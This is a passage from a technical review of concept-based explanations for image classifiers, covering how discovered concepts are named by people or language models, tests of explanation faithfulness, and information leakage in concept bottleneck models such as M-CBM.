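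Balayn and colleagues compared SECA with ACE on classifiers with known or likely biases. In photographs of lobsters, sharks and tench (a freshwater fish), SECA's leading concepts for one classifier included "tench body", "lobster claw" and "blue water", while ACE's patches yielded only "white or light grey" and "white or beige". In their example of why such patches are hard to name, a set showing grey water, a grey fin and a shark's grey belly could represent either the colour or the shark.

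This comparison favours naming regions within whole photographs, but the researchers themselves supplied the words for both methods. They also discarded any ACE concept they could not recognise in at least five of its ten patches. Independent users might have recognised more in ACE's patches or less in SECA's regions.

Words also made it possible to combine concepts. For example, the table could show that stripes without a flashing light indicated a van rather than an ambulance, while the absence of a light is hard to show with image patches.

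In a separate test, Balayn and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers name the concepts and compared the resulting concepts with their own. At the finest level of detail, only 48% of the workers' concepts matched the researchers', and they covered 61% of the researchers' concepts. Much of the mismatch came from vocabulary, as when workers wrote "oyster" and "shrimp" where the researchers had written "shellfish". The software also made mistakes when merging words, such as grouping a lobster's "antenna" with terms for network equipment.

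Balayn and colleagues count the workers' more specific names as an advantage, since workers distinguished dorsal from caudal fins and named species such as carp and muskellunge. But the only fish classes were tench and great white shark, so those species names were probably wrong. Even a correct name can overstate what the network detects. A worker who recognises the fin writes "dorsal fin", but the network may respond to any grey triangle against blue water.

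In a clearer example, the researchers planted a bias by stamping dates and city names onto photographs of pedestrians, so that a classifier could tell men from women by the text. SECA then reported a weak but statistically significant association with "coat", because the coats were next to the text. "Coat" correctly described what the annotators saw in the highlighted area, but the classifier had most likely relied on the text.

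### Names written by software

In *LLEXICORP*, Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to name the concepts. An existing method finds the five channels in a network that contributed most to an output, along with images that strongly activate each channel. GPT-4o describes what each channel's images have in common, then explains how that pattern appears in the image being classified and how it relates to the predicted class. Finally, it writes a summary.

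In a survey, 21 volunteers judged the texts for eight images. The table shows how often they agreed with four statements about the concepts.

| Statement | All five concepts | Most relevant concept | Fifth concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits the example images | 78% | 94% | 70% |
| It identifies the highlighted area in the new image | 61% | 85% | 52% |
| The explanation of the concept's presence is reasonable | 67% | 92% | 60% |
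| That explanation is useful for understanding the prediction | 65% | 92% | 57% |

The volunteers also found the summaries helpful in 75% of cases, but more helpful than the individual descriptions in only 33%. No group saw the pictures without the text, so the survey doesn't show how much the names added.

Descriptions fitted the example images better than they fitted the new image. Kůr and colleagues attribute this to unclear highlighting, but a name that is too narrow would have the same effect. For example, one channel responded to the French fries in a photograph of a cheeseburger. Its example images showed things like matchsticks and pipes, and GPT-4o had named it "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns". The channel may respond to long parallel shapes of any material, in which case "wooden" makes the name too narrow.

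GPT-4o then generated an explanation that French fries supported the prediction because they are commonly served with cheeseburgers. The two foods do often go together, but nobody had tested whether the network used that association. The instructions to GPT-4o encourage such explanations. If the concept is "sand" and the photograph shows a camel on grass, GPT-4o is supposed to report that the network recognised sand, because camels and sand often go together. The user would read about sand that isn't in the picture, while the channel may have responded to the colour of the camel. Current language models would probably describe the images better, but they would still have to guess which visible property activated the channel.

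Names can also be too broad. Someone who reads "car" for a concept that responds only to side mirrors would expect it to respond to every car. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) tests naming on concepts whose correct names are known, by treating human-drawn outlines of 40 object parts as the activations of perfect concepts. CLIP-Dissect, which does not use where in the image a concept is active, tended to give the name of the whole object. Using the location substantially reduced this tendency.

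Some methods also force a name onto every concept. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) describes a procedure that scores 20,000 common English words for each discovered concept and keeps the highest-scoring one, even if none of them fits. In the instructions for their ratings study, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues told participants that a concept can be visually clear yet hard to put into a word. Such concepts may become less clear when software names them.

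People may nevertheless like automatic names. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared machine-written names for a language model's concepts with names written by nine people. In blind ratings, 79% of the scores for machine-written names were 4 or higher, versus 63% for human-written names. These concepts came from text, so the result may not carry over to images.

A high rating shows only that a name fits the evidence on the screen, and the name may not fit the concept in general. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), which also concerns text, warns that generated names can sound plausible even with little evidence for them. Automated checks can have a similar limitation. Wittenmayer and colleagues had a language model judge whether the things CFM named were present in an image, but something can be present without being what activated the concept.

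### How much of the contrast remains

Someone who reads "blue water" in an explanation cannot tell whether a person listed the concept in advance or named it after a heat map highlighted the sea. Naming discovered concepts this way therefore removes most of the difference that readers can see between them and hand-labelled concepts. Showing hand-labelled concepts as example images without their names would also reduce that difference.

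Even after it is named, a discovered concept such as the basketball jerseys has the advantage that nobody had to think of it in advance. A heat map that nobody can name is still shown as "other", whereas an explanation using hand-labelled concepts gives no sign that a concept nobody thought to list is missing.

An advantage of hand labelling is that the name comes with labelled images, which researchers can use to measure how often a network's concept scores are right, as Koh and colleagues did for the CUB attributes. A name added after discovery usually has no such images, so to check it, people would have to mark the named property in new photographs and see whether the concept responds to it. But the labels themselves can be wrong. *Hide and Seek* (2026) lists Broden concepts whose example images do not fit their names, and Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the same neuron could be labelled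 "pool table" or "horse", depending on the dataset.

None of these studies compared how well people predicted a classifier's output when shown the same discovered concepts with and without names. Names might not have helped the participants who did so badly with the block animals. If a concept highlighted the whole animal, the person naming it would have had to guess whether it referred to the animal's colour, its shape or the position of its legs. Participants would then have taken that guess as a fact about the classifier.

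## Tests of whether the concepts are the ones the model uses

People may recognise an explanation's concepts and rate it highly, and still form false beliefs about the classifier. In the tests of ICE, people found the most faithful concepts the hardest to match. Participants in the railway studies preferred concept images that closely resembled the photograph, even where variety would have been a better sign. Researchers therefore have to check the explanation against the model itself.

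*How do I fool you?* (2019) shows that people can wrongly trust a model when nobody checks that the explanation matches how it works. In an online study with 41 domain experts, those who saw how a model really worked found it untrustworthy, while those who saw an explanation that left out race and gender were very likely to trust it. That model did not classify images, but *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) reports a similar tendency with medical images. When the model was wrong, people's confidence in it tended to rise with the amount of explanation.

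Faithfulness sometimes affects how people respond to explanations. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), participants reported the same trust in an accurate classifier whether its explanations were truthful or random, but they followed its recommendations more often when the explanations were truthful. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) found that faulty explanations did not significantly reduce people's reliance on a model that estimated ages. However, the data were compatible with faulty explanations moving people's guesses up to about a year and a half further from the model's, so some participants may have noticed the faults.

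### One classifier, two explanations

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how many concepts people can use, and also ran two analyses of hand-labelled concepts without participants. In one, they used ADE20K and Pascal, two labelled collections within Broden, to explain the same classifier, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For each collection, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from the concepts annotators had marked in the picture.

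The leading concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but plaything and road with Pascal. Someone who saw only the ADE20K explanation would think the classifier had learned sensible things about hockey arenas, while the Pascal explanation alone would make it look badly broken. The explanations probably differ because the two collections contain different things. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20K's, and "dog" was a leading concept for "corn field" only with Pascal.

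Other methods had the same problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues used each collection to name 123 of the classifier's units, and 60 of them received very different names from the two collections. They also trained concept activation vectors for 32 concepts on each collection. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Yet the vectors generally detected their concepts well, so a user who checked only that would not have noticed the problem.

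Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing labelled images that resemble the classifier's training images, but few large collections have concept labels. Discovery methods have an advantage here because they can use the training images themselves. However, the study did not test any discovery methods, and a different set of images could also change the concepts they find.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

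The other analysis tested an assumption behind many explanations, that a network which recognises bathrooms by their bathtubs should be able to recognise bathtubs. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from a network's activations, and compared how well these detected the concepts with how well a network recognised the classes. Their measure, normalised average precision, is high when images with the concept rank above images without it, and treats all concepts and classes as equally common.

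| Collection | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts, scene classes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| CUB attributes, bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

An existing explanation method gave toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door as the five main concepts for "bathroom". The bathroom class scored 43.3%, toilet scored 39.9% and the other four concepts scored less than 20% each. For all ten scenes the researchers examined, at least one concept was harder to learn than the scene itself.

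The low scores overstate how poorly the network detects these concepts. If a concept occurs in 1 of every 200 images, a detector that finds 90% of the cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other images will be right only about 4% of the time when it reports the concept. A network could also combine weak evidence of a toilet, a shower and a bathtub to classify an image confidently as a bathroom. The analysis therefore does not prove that the classifier ignores these concepts, but it does show that an explanation can list concepts that the network detects poorly. A reader would probably assume that the network detects them well.

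### Information leakage

Concept bottleneck models compute the class from the concept scores, which is meant to ensure that the model uses the named concepts. But a score can contain information beyond the concept it is named after, a problem known as information leakage.

Suppose two equally common species both have brown wings. The label "brown wing" is 1 for every bird, so it says nothing about the species. If the model gives one species a score of 0.91 and the other 0.97, the score identifies the species perfectly, and the final layer can learn to use the difference. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this kind of leakage as

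I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true concept label, Ĉ is the model's version of it, Y is the class, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In the example, the label reveals 0 bits about the species and the score reveals 1 bit. A score can also contain information about other concepts, which Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure separately.

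Leakage is sometimes visible. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a model that predicts pain in sheep from photographs of their faces. It classified six of eleven noses as "extended V" when annotators had marked those six as "shallow U". It predicted that all six sheep were free of pain, and the wrong nose shape counted towards that prediction. The model had evidently learned some visual cue that pain-free sheep share, which it labelled "extended V". Someone who knows sheep could spot this mistake, but nobody would suspect leakage from a score of 0.97 instead of 0.91 for a brown wing.

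### Where the accuracy on bird photographs comes from

Saralajew and colleagues examined where the accuracy of bottleneck models on CUB comes from. They trained classifiers to identify the species using only the annotators' concept labels for each photograph. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Widely used bottleneck models exceed 70% on the same birds, so they must be using information that these labels do not contain.

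Some of that information may be legitimate, because the yes-or-no labels contain mistakes and, unlike scores, can't record how dark a wing is. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as a reference point rather than an upper limit.

The models' accuracy on the concepts is also suspiciously high. They matched the species-level labels about 95% of the time, whereas the labels for individual photographs match them only 82% of the time. Some of this gap comes from annotators' mistakes, which a good model would not repeat. But the easiest way to reach 95% is to recognise the species and infer its typical attributes, including the colour of legs that the photograph does not show. The model would then be deriving the concepts from the species, which is the reverse of what the explanation claims.

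The audit found that some class information can bypass the concept scores shown to the user. Concept embedding models, a popular variant, represent each concept internally as a list of numbers but display only a single score. They identified 77% of the birds correctly, while a simple classifier given only the displayed scores identified 70% and one given the internal lists identified 75%. The gap between the full model and the scores-only classifier was smaller for an ordinary bottleneck model, 73% against 69%, so most of its class information was in the scores.

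Saralajew and colleagues restricted each concept score to a small patch of the image, then measured how well a simple classifier could identify the species from the scores.

| What a concept score could draw on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
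| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

With 33-pixel patches, the scores were roughly as informative about the species as the annotators' labels. Much of the extra accuracy therefore seems to come from other parts of the image. The comparison is inexact because small patches also cut off shapes and patterns that belong to a concept, and the networks may differ in other ways.

#### Looking at the head to judge the wing

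Because the patches were small, the researchers could also see where in the image each score came from. They checked whether the score peaked near the body part the concept was named after. With species-level labels, it did so 80% of the time for head concepts but only 18% for body concepts. The model often scored body, wing and tail concepts from the head. This shortcut fits the training task, because every bird of a species has the same labels and the head is a good guide to the species. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% and 46%, so the shortcut was weaker, although scores for tail and leg concepts still rarely peaked in the right place.

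In another test, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept referred to. The concept embedding model's score for that concept fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, and a user watching the scores would not have seen why.

A person correcting the "brown wing" score looks at the wing, but the final layer may have learned to treat that score as evidence from the head about the species. Such mismatches may help explain why clinicians' corrections generally did not improve the model's diagnoses in the skin experiment by Furby and colleagues. However, the audit covered only birds and did not test corrections.

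### Concepts chosen by people and by an algorithm

Even when people define all the concepts, they may not choose the ones most useful to a model. In *Selective Concept Models*, Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023) trained a bird classifier to work with any subset of 28 CUB concepts, such as "wing colour" and "bill shape", by hiding a random selection of them each time during training. For a new photograph, an algorithm starts with all 28 and repeatedly drops the concept whose removal leaves the classifier most certain of its answer. At the algorithm's best setting, six concepts remained, and the classifier was right 76.1% of the time, about the same as with all 28.

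The researchers then asked 30 people to select the concepts they considered relevant for identifying the bird in a photograph. Each person judged 30 photographs, making 900 selections in total. Different people's selections for the same bird varied widely, differing by 9.6 concepts on average. The classifier was less accurate when it used only the concepts people had selected than when it used the same number of concepts picked at random.

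People often chose general properties such as "shape" and "bill length", which the algorithm rarely kept. They seldom chose "nape colour" or "under-tail colour", and some said they had trouble understanding such terms. Barker and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were not necessarily bird experts. Experts might have chosen better.

The result also concerns which concepts help the classifier, not which ones help a person identify a bird. The classifier used predicted scores from a model trained on species-level labels, the kind that encouraged shortcuts in the CUB audit. The score for "nape colour" may be useful partly because it contains leaked information about the species. If so, people could choose concepts that are sensible for the bird in the photograph but work badly for the classifier. Whether or not there was leakage, a list that seems natural to people can be a poor guide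 to what the model relies on. All 28 concepts were hand-labelled, so the study compares ways of selecting concepts, not hand-labelled concepts with discovered ones.

### Building a bottleneck from what the network has learned

If people's lists fit the model poorly, one solution is to take the concepts from the model. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, with a method called M-CBM (LCBM is by a different team). They argue that concepts chosen in advance may not be enough to predict the class, or may be impossible to learn from the images. Language models, for example, proposed "warm to the touch" and "medical report" as concepts for skin lesions. They also hope that people can learn from concepts taken from models, as chess grandmasters have learned from concepts extracted from AlphaZero.

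M-CBM starts from an ordinary trained classifier and works in four steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder breaks the classifier's activations down into separate concepts.
2. The language model GPT-4.1 names each concept after comparing ten images that activate it with ten that do not.
3. GPT-4.1 marks the concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images.
4. A new layer learns to predict these labels from the activations, and a final layer computes the class from the predictions.

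The third step is included because a name is only a guess about what the autoencoder found. The bottleneck learns the named property from scratch instead of using the autoencoder's concepts directly. Naming and labelling the bird model's 278 concepts cost about $45, or about 16 cents each.

To compare bottlenecks fairly, De Santis and colleagues limited how many concepts each explanation needed. They counted how many of the largest contributions it takes to cover 95% of the total. For a photograph of a great grey shrike, the contributions were 4.64 for "black mask across eyes", 1.75 for a grey body with white underparts, 1.60 for white wingbars, 0.30 for a dark cap and 0.23 for black wings on a light body. These add up to 8.52, and 95% of that is 8.09. The first three cover 7.99 and the first four cover 8.29, so this explanation needs four concepts. The table shows each model's accuracy when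 its explanations needed five concepts on average.

| Model | Where the concepts come from | Birds | Skin lesions | Everyday images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | No concepts | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | The original classifier | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, modified | A language model | 69.1% | 64.6% | Not tested |
| Label-free bottleneck | A language model | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
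| DN-CBM, better version | CLIP's activations | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

M-CBM was the most accurate bottleneck on all three sets of images. DN-CBM also uses a sparse autoencoder, but it takes its concepts from the general-purpose network CLIP, and it was the least accurate. Discovering concepts automatically was therefore not enough, and it seems to have helped to discover them in a network trained for the same task. Gong and colleagues, who also work with CLIP, make the related argument that a network may have trouble distinguishing concepts chosen without regard to it.

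The table does not show that discovered concepts beat hand-labelled ones, because none of the competing models used hand-labelled concepts. It also contains no human results. GPT-4.1's labels are another weakness, because a concept it labelled wrongly may no longer be the one the original classifier used. When De Santis and colleagues had it label the CUB attributes the same way, it agreed with the human annotators only 69% of the time, or 74% when it received one image at a time. The human labels are noisy too, and newer language models would probably do better.

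#### Random words as concepts

M-CBM also leaks information. De Santis and colleagues replaced its concept names with meaningless ones such as "bird pizza", had GPT-4.1 label images for these, and retrained the bottleneck. Accuracy should have fallen sharply if it depended on the meaning of the concepts. When explanations used ten or more concepts, the random words did about as well as the real ones. With three to five, the real concepts did better, but random words still scored far above chance. One reason is that the bird classifier has only 512 activations at the relevant layer, so a few hundred different numbers calculated from them preserve much of the original information, whatever they are named.

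The original version of VLG-CBM did even worse on this test. It matched the ordinary classifier's accuracy with only one or two random words per explanation, because it labels each concept only on images of the classes that concept was assigned to. This makes learning the concept almost the same as learning the class, so the researchers used a modified version in their comparison.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images so that they no longer match. A model that relied on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing. The label-free bottleneck leaked strongly, because its final layer could predict the class from the exact concept scores. Leakage therefore affects hand-labelled, generated and discovered concepts.

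The original classifiers are also still more accurate than M-CBM, by about 3 points for birds, 7 for skin lesions and 4 for everyday images. De Santis acknowledges in MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* that black-box models still outperform the team's. The paper adds that only the last step of a bottleneck can be inspected. How the model computes a concept score remains hidden, so nobody can be sure that it learned the concept as intended.

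### When leakage may be acceptable

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, and a model that uses only those concepts will be inaccurate. The accuracy gap between label-free bottlenecks and ordinary networks suggests that automatically obtained lists are incomplete too. With only 22 of the CUB concepts, a bottleneck designed to prevent leakage identified 48% of the birds. A version with 500 additional, unnamed numbers identified 73% and predicted the 22 concepts almost as well.

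An unnamed channel like this can make correcting the concepts useless, because the final layer may rely on the channel and ignore them. Espinosa Zarlenga prevents this by also training the model to give the right class when the true concept values replace the predicted ones. After this training, simulated corrections improved the model's accuracy. On average, 4.3 of each species' five largest weights matched those in the model designed not to leak. Two training runs of that stricter model shared 4.5, so the leaky model seems to use the named concepts in much the same way.

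This is a good argument for the model but a weaker one for its explanations, because the comparison covers only the five largest weights, and hundreds of small ones can add up. Since the unnamed numbers raised accuracy by 25 points, they must determine many of the predictions, and a user who sees only the 22 concepts would not know which predictions those are. An explanation could report the combined contribution of the unnamed numbers, as M-CBM's explanations do with a final line for all the remaining concepts. But if the extra information is inside the score for "brown wing", there is no separate contribution to report.
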